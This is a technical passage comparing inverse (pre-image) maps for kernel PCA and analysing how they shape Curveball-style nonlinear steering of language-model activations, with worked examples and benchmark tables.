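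In kernel PCA, the weights g are a linear function of the kernel coordinates z plus a constant, and y is linear in g for any η. Adding a fixed vector to z therefore shifts y by a vector that is the same for every activation. If the method also adds back the residual, the output is exactly x plus that shift, which is ordinary linear steering with a direction derived from a kernel. Making the edit follow a curve requires a nonlinear inverse map.

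Honeine and Richard compared the three methods on ten noisy images of digits, each with 784 pixels, after training on 1,000 images. The fixed-point iteration gave poor images even after 10,000 steps and took up to an hour. The distance method gave realistic digits in five minutes, and the conformal map gave better ones in 1.5 seconds. They judged the results by eye on only ten images, but the differences in time are too large to be due to chance.

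The formula always returns a vector, so the feature-space error is the main check. A nearly singular K is a warning sign, because K⁻¹ then magnifies small errors. That may be why the method failed completely with the cosine kernel in the 2026 benchmark by N'konzi and Klus, which also covers learned maps. *Local Isomorphism to Solve the Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods* describes a related method that matches inner products only within a neighborhood. It also has a closed form and works for non-differentiable kernels.

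### Pulling the answer toward the original activation

Abrahamsen and Hansen deal with unstable answers by adding a penalty for moving away from the input x. They minimize

‖φ(y) − t‖² + λ‖y − x‖².

For the Gaussian kernel the fixed-point step becomes

y ← (Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾) x⁽ⁱ⁾ + λσ²x) / (Σᵢ gᵢ k(y, x⁽ⁱ⁾) + λσ²).

The average now includes the original activation x as one more point, with weight λσ². If all the kernel values are zero, the step returns to x instead of dividing zero by zero. Each step takes practically the same amount of computation as before.

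They trained on 400 digits and, for each of 400 noisy test digits, started the search from 40 different training images. With a narrow kernel, the plain iteration returned widely different answers for the same digit, while the penalized version with λ = 0.001 returned nearly the same answer every time. Kwok and Tsang's method needs no starting point, but its errors still varied widely from digit to digit when the kernel was narrow. All the methods worked well with wide kernels, but a very wide kernel is close to linear, so the instability appears where kernel PCA can do something that ordinary PCA cannot.

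In their experiments, the penalty slightly reduced noise removal. It can do much more harm in steering, where the activation is supposed to move, than in denoising, where the clean image should be close to the noisy one. In the example with σ = 0.5, λ has to be about 1.62 or more to guarantee a single answer for every x. With λ = 1.7 and x = 0.9, the answer is 0.58, while the plain iteration goes nearly to 0. The penalty removes the ambiguity, but it also removes about two thirds of the edit and raises the feature-space error from 0.71 to 0.99. If the activation barely responds to an increase in steering strength, λ may be too large.

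The value 0.001 doesn't carry over to other data either. Its effect depends on the size of λσ² relative to the sum of the other weights, which is 1 when the match is exact. In the narrow-kernel setting that Abrahamsen and Hansen illustrate, 2σ² is 50 and λσ² is 0.025. With σ = 50, the same λ makes λσ² 2.5, and the original activation outweighs all the training activations together. A small λσ² also preserves little of the original activation outside the span of the training activations, only about 2% when λσ² is 0.025.

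### From digit images to language-model activations

The results for all these methods come from images of digits and small artificial data sets. None of the papers that introduced them tested language-model activations. The largest inputs in the experiments above had 784 numbers, and the results could differ in several ways for activations with 4,096.

The choice of bandwidth σ affects how close the edit is to linear. Mika and colleagues, in their experiments on digits, and Kwok and Tsang set 2σ² to about the average squared distance between two training images, which makes a typical kernel value about 0.37. If activations were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, squared distances would vary by only about 2%, and nearly all kernel values would lie between 0.35 and 0.39. The fixed-point average would then usually be close to the plain weighted sum Σᵢ gᵢx⁽ⁱ⁾, and the edit close to linear.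 With a σ ten times smaller, a typical kernel value would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, near the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can represent, and single training activations would dominate the average. Real activations are not spread evenly, so their distances vary more, by an amount that differs between layers and has to be measured.

Kernel PCA also becomes less reliable when there are few examples and many dimensions. *A Cure for Variance Inflation in High Dimensional Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Abrahamsen and Hansen, 2011) shows that it suffers from variance inflation, meaning that the training points spread out more along the components than new points do. The paper proposes a rescaling that largely corrects this. Without a correction, a steering vector computed from training coordinates may be too long for the new activations it is added to, whichever inverse map is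 used.

Speed matters because a steered model needs one inversion for every generated token at every edited layer. With 2,000 training activations of 4,096 numbers, one fixed-point step takes about 8 million multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters uses roughly 8 billion per token, so 100 steps add about 10%, and 10,000 steps take ten times as much computation as running the model. The steps must also run one after another, which is inefficient on graphics processors. The distance method avoids this iteration. It can get its distances from stored kernel coordinates, and the least-squares problem with ten neighbors is small. The conformal map needs even less computation. Its matrix can be computed in advance, which leaves only d × q multiplications per token, about 400,000 with 100 components.

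Finally, later tokens attend to the edited activations of earlier ones, whereas test images don't depend on each other. If the search for one token ends near 0 and the search for the next ends near 2, the steering changes abruptly mid-sentence for reasons unrelated to the text. Experiments on separate images can't show how often that would happen or how much it would harm a language model's output.

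## Learning a map from kernel coordinates to activations

One can fit a single inverse map D in advance and apply it to every edited z, instead of solving a new problem for each one. Training pairs are easy to get, because any known activation x⁽ⁱ⁾ can be encoded as z⁽ⁱ⁾ = E(x⁽ⁱ⁾). D is then trained to recover x⁽ⁱ⁾ from z⁽ⁱ⁾. Bakır and colleagues noticed that earlier methods did not use these pairs. They also argued that a learned map could give better results than the nearest pre-image, because the pairs contain information about what real data look like.

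The training pairs available without a search all come from unedited activations. Labeling an edited point would require a search for its pre-image, which brings back the heavy computation and the local minima. Bakır and colleagues warn that a learned map can fail on linear combinations of images that lie far from the training points, and a strong edit produces such a combination. An inverse map's behavior outside its training range therefore matters as much as its fit within that range.

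Except for neural networks, all the maps below return a weighted sum of training activations, D(z) = Σᵣ wᵣ(z) x⁽ʳ⁾, and differ only in the weights. If there are 2,000 training activations with 4,096 dimensions each, these sums span at most 2,000 dimensions and miss at least 2,096, so adding back the residual matters here too.

### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a function to examples while penalizing large weights. Bakır and colleagues use a kernel version, with a second kernel κ that compares coordinate vectors instead of activations. Let X be the matrix with the training activations as columns, K_z the table of values κ(z⁽ⁱ⁾, z⁽ʲ⁾), and κ_z the column of values between a new z and the training coordinates. In its usual form, the map is

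D(z) = X(K_z + ρI)⁻¹κ_z.

A small ρ makes D pass close to every training activation, and a large ρ makes it smoother. The user chooses ρ, the kernel κ and its width, and the number of components q.

Good values for the width and ρ vary widely. Bakır and colleagues used a width of 1 and ρ = 1 for digits, but a width of 0.15 and ρ = 10⁻⁷ for video frames, where they picked the values that looked best. On 100 noisy digits, the learned map had a squared error of 29.2, against 31.6 for a gradient search and 13.8 for ordinary PCA. They still preferred the learned map's images because the PCA images looked worse. That preference doesn't carry over to steering, where later layers use the numerical values and appearance doesn't matter.

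The Python library scikit-learn, where many users will meet this method, reuses the first kernel, with the same settings, as κ in the inverse map (*_kernel_pca.py*). This can work badly with a Gaussian kernel, because kernel coordinates have much smaller norms than activations. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the default kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/4096). Two coordinate vectors are never more than √2 apart, so all values of κ lie between 0.9995 and 1. The map then approximately multiplies component j by 2γλⱼ/(2γλⱼ + ρ), where γ is 1/4096 and λⱼ is the component's eigenvalue. With the default ρ of 1, a component with an eigenvalue of 100 shrinks to about 5% of its size, and the map returns nearly the mean activation for any input. Using a much smaller ρ fixes this.

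### Weighted averages

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator needs no fitting. It averages the training activations, with more weight on those whose coordinates are close to z:

D(z) = Σᵣ κ(z, z⁽ʳ⁾) x⁽ʳ⁾ / Σᵣ κ(z, z⁽ʳ⁾).

The main choice is the width of κ. If it is too wide, D's outputs all move toward the mean of the training activations, and if it is too narrow, D returns copies of single training activations. Pandey and colleagues use a version of this method and also tune the number of neighbors.

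With a positive κ such as the Gaussian, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result lies in the convex hull of the training activations, the smallest convex set that contains them. Pandey and colleagues instead take the weights from the target's inner products with the training images. After an edit, some of these weights can be negative, and the result may then fall outside the convex hull.

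Staying inside the hull is safe, but the hull is small. If there are fewer training activations than dimensions, the hull has no volume, and a new activation will almost never lie in it. The round-trip error is then above zero for nearly every new activation, whatever the width.

### Neural networks

A neural network can also learn D from the same pairs, typically by minimizing the round-trip error. Kernelized concept erasure uses such a network. Czaja and Ji (2026), in *Comparative Analysis in Pre-image Algorithms of Kernel PCA*, train two adversarial versions, in which one network turns kernel coordinates into images and a second learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The first is trained to produce images that the second can't distinguish from real ones. One version, WGAN-KPCAnet, limits how fast the second network's score can change with its input, which usually makes training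 more stable. The user has to choose the architecture, how strictly to enforce this limit, and how often to update each network.

This work comes from Ji's (2025) dissertation, *Uncertainty in Directional Representations, Preimages of Kernel Transformations and Applications*, which compares three conventional methods (fixed-point iteration, kernel ridge regression and a method based on the Nyström approximation) on handwritten digits, small color photographs and house numbers, with and without noise. Ji reports that WGAN-KPCAnet consistently beat the best of the three.

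These tests reconstruct images and involve no edited coordinates. Adversarial training also rewards outputs that look typical. In steering, this keeps the returned activation near those the model normally produces, but an activation that is typical for the edited coordinates may not be the right one for this token.

### The affine decoder

N'konzi and Klus propose a map that needs no second kernel. They start from the coordinate functions, the points pᵢ in the feature space with ⟨φ(x), pᵢ⟩ = xᵢ. Write ⟨φ(x), p⟩ = x for all d of these equations together. The target in kernel PCA is

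t = φ̄ + Σⱼ zⱼψⱼ,  with ψⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ(φ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − φ̄).

Taking the inner product with p turns every image into its activation. The mean image φ̄ becomes the mean activation x̄, and the component ψⱼ becomes Σᵢ cᵢⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̄). If X̃ holds the centered activations as columns and A_q holds the weight vectors c₁, …, c_q as columns, the result is

D(z) = x̄ + X̃A_q z.

This map is affine, meaning a constant plus a matrix times z, and it has the smallest total squared error on the training activations of any affine map. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the training coordinates. Because these coordinates average to zero, the best constant is x̄ and the best matrix is X̃Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹. In kernel PCA, ZZᵀ is the diagonal matrix Λ of the q eigenvalues and Zᵀ equals A_qΛ, so the best matrix simplifies to X̃A_q. This proof works for any kernel, whether or not it has coordinate functions.

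The decoder is therefore ordinary linear regression from kernel coordinates to activations. The derivation replaces each image φ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) in t = Σᵢ gᵢφ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) with its activation x⁽ⁱ⁾, so the output is Σᵢ gᵢx⁽ⁱ⁾. Honeine and Richard's earlier conformal map gives the same output when its penalty η is zero. With η = 0, the conformal map also reduces to ordinary PCA for the linear kernel, although N'konzi and Klus name the fixed-point iteration as the only earlier method that they know of with this property.

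Two limits follow from the regression view. Column j of X̃A_q is the covariance between the activation and coordinate j, divided by the variance of that coordinate. If a coordinate is uncorrelated with every entry of the activation, as the squared radius is for points spread evenly around circles, its column is zero and editing it doesn't change the decoder's output. The reconstructed training activations also differ from x̄ only in q directions, so they can't be more accurate than those of ordinary PCA with q components, which is optimal for that task. A kernel can still help this decoder remove noise or separate classes.

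For noisy data, N'konzi and Klus add a regularized version that multiplies component j by λⱼ/(λⱼ + mδ), where m is the number of training points and δ is a tunable constant.

### Outside the training range

A small example shows how differently these maps extrapolate. Suppose activations and kernel coordinates are single numbers, and the training pairs are z = −1, 0, 1 with activations 4, 5, 6. One ridge map uses a Gaussian κ of width 1, and the other uses the polynomial κ (z·z′ + 1)³. Both use a ρ close to zero, so they fit all three pairs.

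| Inverse map | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, Gaussian κ | 5.50 | 5.79 | 5.92 | 5.99 |
| Ridge regression, Gaussian κ | 6.00 | 3.60 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Same, on activations with the mean removed | 6.00 | 5.69 | 5.16 | 5.00 |
| Ridge regression, polynomial κ | 6.00 | 8.50 | 14.00 | 40.00 |
| Affine decoder | 6.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |

The weighted average never exceeds 6. As z moves along a direction v, the weight of a training point farther along v grows exponentially relative to the weight of one less far along. A long enough edit therefore gives all the weight to the training activation farthest along v, and every steered token gets that same activation, regardless of what the token's own activation was.

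In ridge regression with a Gaussian κ, every kernel value in κ_z goes to zero as z moves away from the training coordinates. D(z) therefore goes to zero too, or to the mean activation if the method subtracts the mean before fitting and adds it back afterwards. Either way, raising the steering strength eventually makes the edit less effective, which someone could mistake for a property of the language model.

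How soon the decline starts depends on the width of κ. With the scikit-learn default for inputs of 4,096 numbers, the width is about 45, while the coordinate vectors of real activations are shorter than √2. An edit would have to be tens of times longer than that to reach the decline. Over shorter distances, a Gaussian this wide is almost a low-degree polynomial, so D can grow like a polynomial if ρ is small enough for D to fit curves.

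A polynomial κ makes the map grow too quickly. The map in the table, 5 + 0.75z + 0.25z³, matches the training pairs perfectly but returns 40 at z = 5. In general, a kernel of degree 3 gives a cubic in z, so doubling a long edit multiplies the change in the activation by about eight.

The affine decoder has the same slope everywhere, so doubling the edit doubles the change in the activation. This is the most predictable behavior of the five, but an edit can move the activation outside the region where real activations lie. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, also becomes affine far out in any direction, but its slope there depends on details of the training run and can't be predicted from the fit.

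One can also combine the two kinds of map. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) describes regression with a Gaussian part plus an explicit polynomial, and illustrates it with a straight trend that has two bumps. Here, one could fit the affine decoder first, then fit Gaussian ridge regression to the residuals. The combined map could follow curves inside the training range and would keep the affine slope outside it.

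### The 2026 benchmark

N'konzi and Klus compared the maps on USPS, a set of small scans of handwritten digits. They used 2,000 images for training, 1,000 for testing and 100 for choosing the regularization. They tried five kernels (Gaussian, cubic polynomial, sigmoid, cosine and linear), kept 50 or 100 components, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5 to both the training and the test images. The mean squared errors per pixel with the Gaussian kernel, for which they set σ = 40, were:

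| Components | Noise | Ridge regression | Conformal map | Affine decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.0062 | 0.0075 | 0.0074 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00066 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

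On clean images with 50 components, ridge regression had 44% less error than the affine decoder, which can't follow curves in the data. The advantage disappeared as the noise grew, probably because errors from noise outweighed the small gains from following those curves. Steering resembles the clean case because it aims to preserve an activation in full, so this benchmark favors ridge regression for unedited activations.

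The conformal map and the affine decoder tied on clean images for every kernel except the cosine, as expected, since they are two versions of the same formula. With the linear kernel, where the affine decoder is ordinary PCA, its error was 0.0053 for 50 components and 0.00059 for 100, both lower than with the Gaussian kernel. At this bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel did not help an affine map reconstruct clean digits.

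The most dramatic result was with the linear kernel, where ridge regression had an error of 0.35, 66 times that of the affine decoder. The cause is a missing intercept, since N'konzi and Klus ran the regression with scikit-learn, whose code fits it without one. According to the documentation for *sklearn.decomposition.KernelPCA*, the inverse map does not restore the mean of the data when the kernel is linear, and users should use the ordinary PCA class instead. The numbers fit this explanation. Doubling the number of components left the error at 0.35, as it would if the same mean image were missing from every output. The reported signal-to-noise ratios also imply that pixel values span a range of 2, presumably from −1 to 1. On that scale, losing the mean of images that are mostly background should produce an error of about 0.35.

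The missing mean also accounts for most of the failure with the cosine kernel, where the error was 0.30 for both 50 and 100 components. A cosine κ has no constant part either, and it ignores the length of z. The other three kernels take almost the same nonzero value for all pairs of short vectors, which the regression can use as a constant term. So this part of the benchmark is a result about one implementation. If the linear version subtracted the mean and added it back, it would become the affine decoder as ρ goes to zero.

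### Bandwidth and running time

N'konzi and Klus also tested larger data sets, with 2,000 random Fourier features in place of the exact kernel and 100 components. On the 10,000 test digits of MNIST, the errors were:

| Bandwidth σ | Ridge regression | Affine decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.0076 |
| 20 | 0.0052 | 0.0063 |
| 40 | 0.0047 | 0.0062 |

Ridge regression was the most accurate method with wide kernels but did badly with narrow ones. Its error of 0.12 with a narrow kernel is about as large as that of returning a blank image every time, which suggests that the map was predicting values close to zero, although N'konzi and Klus don't investigate the cause. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, ridge regression had an error of 0.19 at σ = 5, compared with 0.041 for the affine decoder, and both had an error of 0.0073 at σ = 40.

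A similar failure occurred on the two nested circles, where σ was about 0.22. Ridge regression put points from one circle onto the other, and tuning the regularization alone didn't fix this, while the affine decoder preserved the shape. Like the fixed-point iteration, ridge regression is therefore least reliable with narrow kernels, the ones that can capture curvature. The affine decoder also degrades as the kernel narrows, but much less sharply. Its error on MNIST was more than twice as high at σ = 5 as at σ = 40.

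The affine decoder was also the fastest method. With 2,000 training and 2,000 test digits on a laptop, it ran 160 times faster than ridge regression and 94 times faster than the conformal map. Its speed advantage over ridge regression grew from 29 times with 500 training images to 845 times with 4,000, because ridge regression solves a system with one equation per training image. On MNIST, the affine decoder took 3 to 7 seconds, compared with 27 to 35.

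These ratios overstate the gain for steering, where one fits the map once and then applies it to each token. With 2,000 training activations of 4,096 numbers each and 100 components, applying ridge regression takes about 8.4 million multiplications and applying the affine decoder takes 0.4 million. Encoding the activation takes another 8.2 million with either method, so the affine decoder only halves the total. Both totals are negligible next to the computation needed to run the model.

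### The error bound

N'konzi and Klus prove a bound on the distance between the decoder's output D(z) and the nearest pre-image y. Let ε = φ(y) − t be the part of the target that even y fails to match. Taking the inner product with p gives y − D(z) = ⟨ε, p⟩, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then yields

‖y − D(z)‖² ≤ ‖ε‖² · ‖p‖²,  where ‖p‖² = Σᵢ ‖pᵢ‖².

The bound is informative only if the coordinate functions have finite norm. For the kernel (x·y + 1)², each has ‖pᵢ‖² = 1/2. In the earlier six-feature example, ‖p‖² is 1 and the best feature-space error was 1.33, so the output must lie within 1.33 of the nearest pre-image. Reading off the coordinates returns the unedited activation, which is 0.88 from that pre-image, so the bound holds even though the decoder loses the edit.

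The bound is uninformative for the Gaussian kernel because the kernel's feature space doesn't contain the coordinate functions, which makes ‖p‖ infinite. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) cites a proof that this space contains no nonzero polynomials, not even constants. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* gives the same result for any set of inputs with a non-empty interior, so ‖p‖ is still infinite when the activations are restricted to a bounded region.

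For the Gaussian kernel, N'konzi and Klus instead use the fact that functions in its feature space can approximate xᵢ as closely as one likes on a closed, bounded region. This is enough to derive the decoder, because t is a finite sum of images, but it doesn't give a useful bound, because the norms of these functions grow without limit as they approach xᵢ. A rough approximation doesn't help much either, since any function in the Gaussian feature space with slope 1 somewhere has a norm of at least σ. With σ = 40 and the 256 pixels of a USPS digit, ‖p‖ would be at least 640. A feature-space error of 0.1 would then guarantee only that the two images are within 64 of each other, which is twice the distance between a completely black image and a completely white one.

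The paper's second inequality replaces ‖ε‖ with the norm of the part of φ(x) that kernel PCA discards, which shrinks with more components. This step assumes that t is the projection of a real activation. If an edit adds a vector of length s to z, ‖ε‖² is only guaranteed to be at most the squared norm of the discarded part plus s², so the bound loosens as the steering gets stronger.

Adding a linear term to the Gaussian kernel makes the bound finite while mostly preserving the kernel. N'konzi and Klus point out that a kernel that has coordinate functions keeps them when any other kernel is added to it. With the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) + b(x·y), each coordinate function has a squared norm of 1/b, so ‖p‖² is d/b. However, the added term makes the feature space more linear, and the bound is loose when b is small.

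### Extreme weights from an ill-conditioned Nyström matrix

The eigenvalues of the landmarks' kernel matrix W explain the extreme weights that the Nyström pre-image, with its weights w = W⁻¹k_q, can produce. If W has eigenvalues μᵢ and eigenvectors uᵢ of length one, then

w = Σᵢ (uᵢ·k_q / μᵢ) uᵢ.

A small eigenvalue magnifies the part of k_q along its eigenvector. For a real activation and a Gaussian kernel, that part is never larger than √μᵢ, which limits the effect. An edited k_q can exceed this limit, as the earlier example with two nearby landmarks showed. The large positive and negative weights nearly cancel in the feature space, because those landmarks have almost the same image there. They cancel less well among the activations, so the result can be far from the data.

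Gaussian kernels are especially prone to this. In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) consider 21 evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1, with σ = 2. The largest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix is at least 1.28 × 10²⁴ times the smallest, while 64-bit arithmetic can resolve a ratio of at most 10²⁰. Rounding errors would make the weights meaningless even without an edit.

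Points in 4,096 dimensions are usually much farther apart, which helps. If 1,000 landmarks were all equally distant, with a kernel value of 0.37 between any two, the ratio would be only about 590. Making σ ten times larger would raise it to about 100,000. Near-duplicates, such as activations of the same token in similar contexts, cause the worst cases, so they are worth removing from the landmarks.

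The standard remedy is Tikhonov regularization, the small constant on the diagonal of W described earlier. Karvonen and Oates report defaults of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ in two software packages, which still allow a millionfold magnification or more. They object that such a constant implicitly changes the model, and recommend less smooth kernels from the Matérn family. Those kernels would also help with the error bound, because on a bounded region the sufficiently smooth ones have coordinate functions of finite, though possibly large, norm.

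In *Differential Spectral Damping*, Vashishtha (2026) tested a more elaborate remedy that suppresses eigenvectors most strongly where eigenvalues are close together. The test used 300 landmarks and 2,000 points on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. At the highest noise level, this method and the simple constant both reduced the error of plain inversion by a factor of 66. At lower noise, the simple constant did slightly better.

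N'konzi and Klus leave a Nyström version of their decoder to future work, but one can also avoid W⁻¹k_q by using least squares, which needs no special property of the kernel. Regressing the activations on their Nyström features, with an intercept and a small ridge penalty, gives the best affine map for those features. The map is fitted to all the training activations, so two nearly identical landmarks affect the result much less.

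## Steering a language model through kernel PCA

Curveball steering, which Raval and colleagues proposed in March 2026, steers a language model by editing kernel PCA coordinates and mapping them back to an activation. It changes each activation by the difference between two outputs of this inverse map. Its results therefore depend heavily on the map, and if the map is affine, the method reduces to linear steering.

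### The procedure

The first four steps run once for each concept, model and layer. The last three run at every token the model generates.

1. Collect activations from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't, and subtract the overall mean.
2. Run kernel PCA on 1,500 to 2,000 of them with k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)ᵖ, where p is 2 or 3, and keep 20 components.
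3. Average the kernel coordinates of each class, take the difference between the two averages, and divide it by its length. The result is a unit vector s.
4. Fit an inverse map D.
5. Encode the current activation x as z = E(x).
6. Compute the residual r = x − D(z).
7. Replace x with D(z + αs) + r.

Raval and colleagues chose a polynomial kernel because it also relates distant activations, while a Gaussian kernel focuses on local neighborhoods. They kept 20 components because the reconstruction curves flattened at around 15 to 25. Using 10 components made both reconstruction and steering worse, and using 30 or 50 hardly improved steering.

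It is less clear which inverse map they used. Their appendix describes a Gaussian weighted average for synthetic data and kernel ridge regression for language-model activations. It then says that the weighted average was more stable for steering, without explaining why the language models got the other map. In the notation used earlier, their formula for ridge regression is

D(z) = X̃(K̃ + ρI)⁻¹c,

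where the column c encodes the target's coordinates in some way they don't specify. A natural choice for c is the target's inner products with the centered training images. In that case c is linear in z, and the formula is exactly the regularized affine decoder of N'konzi and Klus, which has no curvature. On a web page about the method, Raval and colleagues also call the inverse "simply a learnt linear regression", which would make it affine if taken literally.

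The experiments probably used a curved map anyway. Raval and colleagues ran kernel PCA with scikit-learn, whose inverse map applies the polynomial kernel again, this time to the coordinates. They also found that the same step in kernel coordinates moved different activations by different amounts, which can't happen with an affine map. But anyone who reimplements the method from the formula could end up with linear steering without noticing.

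### What the residual cancels

Substituting the residual into the last step gives

y = x + D(z + αs) − D(z).

If the steering strength α is zero, y equals x exactly, however inaccurate D is. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, and 20 coordinates can't hold most of the information in them. Without the residual, every token would lose that information even when α was zero.

Restoring the residual doesn't remove the error from the edit itself. Let T(z) be the activation that a perfect inverse map would return, and let e(z) = D(z) − T(z) be the error of the actual map. The shift in the activation is then wrong by

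e(z + αs) − e(z).

An error cancels out only if it stays the same along the step. If it changes sign, the errors at the start and end add up.

Now suppose that D is affine, so that D(z) = b + Mz for some vector b and matrix M. Then

y = x + αMs.

The vector Ms is the same for every activation, so this is linear steering in a direction chosen partly using kernel PCA. If Curveball steers two tokens differently, the difference must therefore come from the curvature of D.

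Raval and colleagues searched over kernels, degrees and scaling constants for the lowest reconstruction error, but this may not find the map that steers best, because the error at z cancels when there is no edit. A map could be off by the same large vector everywhere and still steer perfectly, while small errors that changed quickly along s could make it steer badly. Steering depends on differences between the map's outputs, which reconstruction error doesn't measure directly. Reconstruction error is still a rough guide, since a map that is accurate everywhere also has accurate differences.

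The residual can also point the wrong way after the edit. Suppose activations lie near a circle of radius 1, the only coordinate is the angle, and D returns the point on the circle at that angle. The activation (1.2, 0) has the residual (0.2, 0). Increasing the angle by 90 degrees moves the decoded point to (0, 1), and adding the residual gives (0.2, 1). The activation has turned by only 79 degrees, and its distance from the center has dropped from 1.2 to 1.02. This can't happen in ordinary PCA, because the residual is perpendicular to all the retained directions and leaves the edited coordinates unchanged. In a real model, most of the residual may lie outside the plane in which the curve bends, and adding that part back doesn't cause this error.

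### An example in one dimension

Suppose three training points at z = 0, 1 and 2 have activations 0, 1 and 4, which lie on the true curve z². Let D be a Gaussian-weighted average of these activations with width 1. At z = 1, the weights are 0.61, 1 and 0.61, so D gives 1.55, although the true activation is 1. Adding back the residual of −0.55 restores the activation if there is no edit.

A step to z = 1.5 gives D(1.5) = 2.11. The activation moves by 2.11 − 1.55 = 0.56 and ends at 1.56, while the true curve moves by 1.25 and ends at 2.25. Here the residual makes the result worse. The map's output at 1.5 is only 0.14 too low, but the method also subtracts the map's 0.55 overestimate at 1, so the total error is 0.69.

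Longer steps do even worse. At z = 4, the map returns 3.76, while the curve's value is 16, and adding the residual lowers the output to 3.22. No steering strength can raise the output above 3.45, because the weighted average never exceeds 4 before the residual is added.

The map also changes how the shift varies from one activation to another. The table shows how far a step of 0.5 moves the activation from each training point, first for the curve above and then for training activations 0, 1 and 2, which lie on a straight line.

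| Start | True curve | Weighted average | True line | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| z = 1 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| z = 2 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

On the curve, the correct shift grows steadily, but the weighted average makes its largest shift in the middle. On the line, every shift should be the same, but the largest is about 50% longer than the smallest. The slope of a Gaussian weighted average depends on how widely the weights are spread over the training points, and near the edge of the data a single point has most of the weight. A method's step can therefore vary from one activation to another even when the data have no curvature.

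### Strong steering with a polynomial map

Ridge regression with a quadratic kernel and a very small penalty would recover both the curve and the line exactly. It would move the activation by the correct 1.25, but only because the true curve is quadratic.

Such a map has a different weakness. If D is quadratic in z, the shift has the form

D(z + αs) − D(z) = α(b + Bz) + α²q,

where the vectors b and q and the matrix B are the same for every token. Only the term αBz differs between tokens, and it grows in proportion to α, while the shared term α²q grows with the square. For D(z) = z², the shift is 2αz + α². At α = 0.5, an activation at z = 2 moves nine times as far as one at z = 0. At α = 10, it moves only 1.4 times as far. With a cubic map, the shared term grows with α³. Strong steering through a polynomial map therefore adds nearly the same vector to every token, as linear steering does,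 unless the shared term happens to be zero.

Raval and colleagues examined how the steering direction varies by taking very small steps in kernel coordinates from many activations, and found that the directions formed distinct clusters. But a polynomial map adapts the direction to the starting activation most when the steps are small, and the steering results come from whichever strength had the largest effect. Their measurement doesn't show how much the directions still varied at that strength.

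### Whether the curvature belongs to the model

Even an exact inverse map can be curved for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose each activation is a single number x, and the kernel coordinate is x³, the feature that dominates the kernel (xy + 1)³ when activations are large. The inverse map is then the cube root. Adding 19 to the coordinate moves an activation of 2 to 3, because 8 + 19 = 27, but moves an activation of 5 only to about 5.24. The shift varies because the encoder is nonlinear, which makes its inverse nonlinear too.

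Raval and colleagues offer several observations as evidence of real structure. They grouped the activations that lacked the corrigible behavior into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector for the whole data set. This is a reason to steer different activations differently, and it doesn't depend on kernel PCA. But it doesn't show that the activations lie on a curve, since separate flat clusters would give the same result.

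They also checked whether Curveball moved an activation farther when its counterpart in the other class was farther away. On Llama, the rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, but −0.42 for corrigibility. For the four tone traits (humor, rudeness, excitement and sadness), it was between −0.002 and 0.14. They suggest using this correlation to choose between Curveball and linear steering. This rule fits their Llama results well, since Curveball outperformed linear steering on all three concepts with a clearly positive correlation and did worse on four of the other five. However, they proposed the rule after seeing those results and report the correlations for only one model.

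Their main evidence for curvature is the distortion test described earlier, which takes the ratio of shortest-path to straight-line distance between two activations' codes. This ratio also rises when a decoder merely stretches its codes, and the way they trained the autoencoders makes such stretching likely. A penalty pulls the codes toward a standard normal distribution, which roughly fixes their spread, while the path length is in the units of the activations. The test also involves no polynomial kernel, so even real distortion wouldn't show that kernel PCA captures it.

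*PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers a model between personas (characters it can take on), uses a similar ratio to predict when a curved path will help. For a pair of personas with a low ratio, the curved and straight paths nearly coincided. This is expected if both distances use the same units, because a path no longer than the straight line must be the straight line. A low ratio is therefore a good reason not to use a curved method. For a pair with a high ratio, the straight path crossed a region with few observed personas, at least in a two-dimensional projection, but this alone doesn't show that the curved path steers better.

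Experiments that involve the model's outputs provide stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered along curves such as the loop of weekdays, also started from the outputs and searched for activation changes that would make them follow a natural sequence. The paths they found traced the curve in the activations. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, give an R² of 0.47 to 0.78 for this experiment, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some curvature thus seems to belong to the model, at least for concepts with a cyclic or sequential structure. The result may not extend to humor and power-seeking, which have no such structure.

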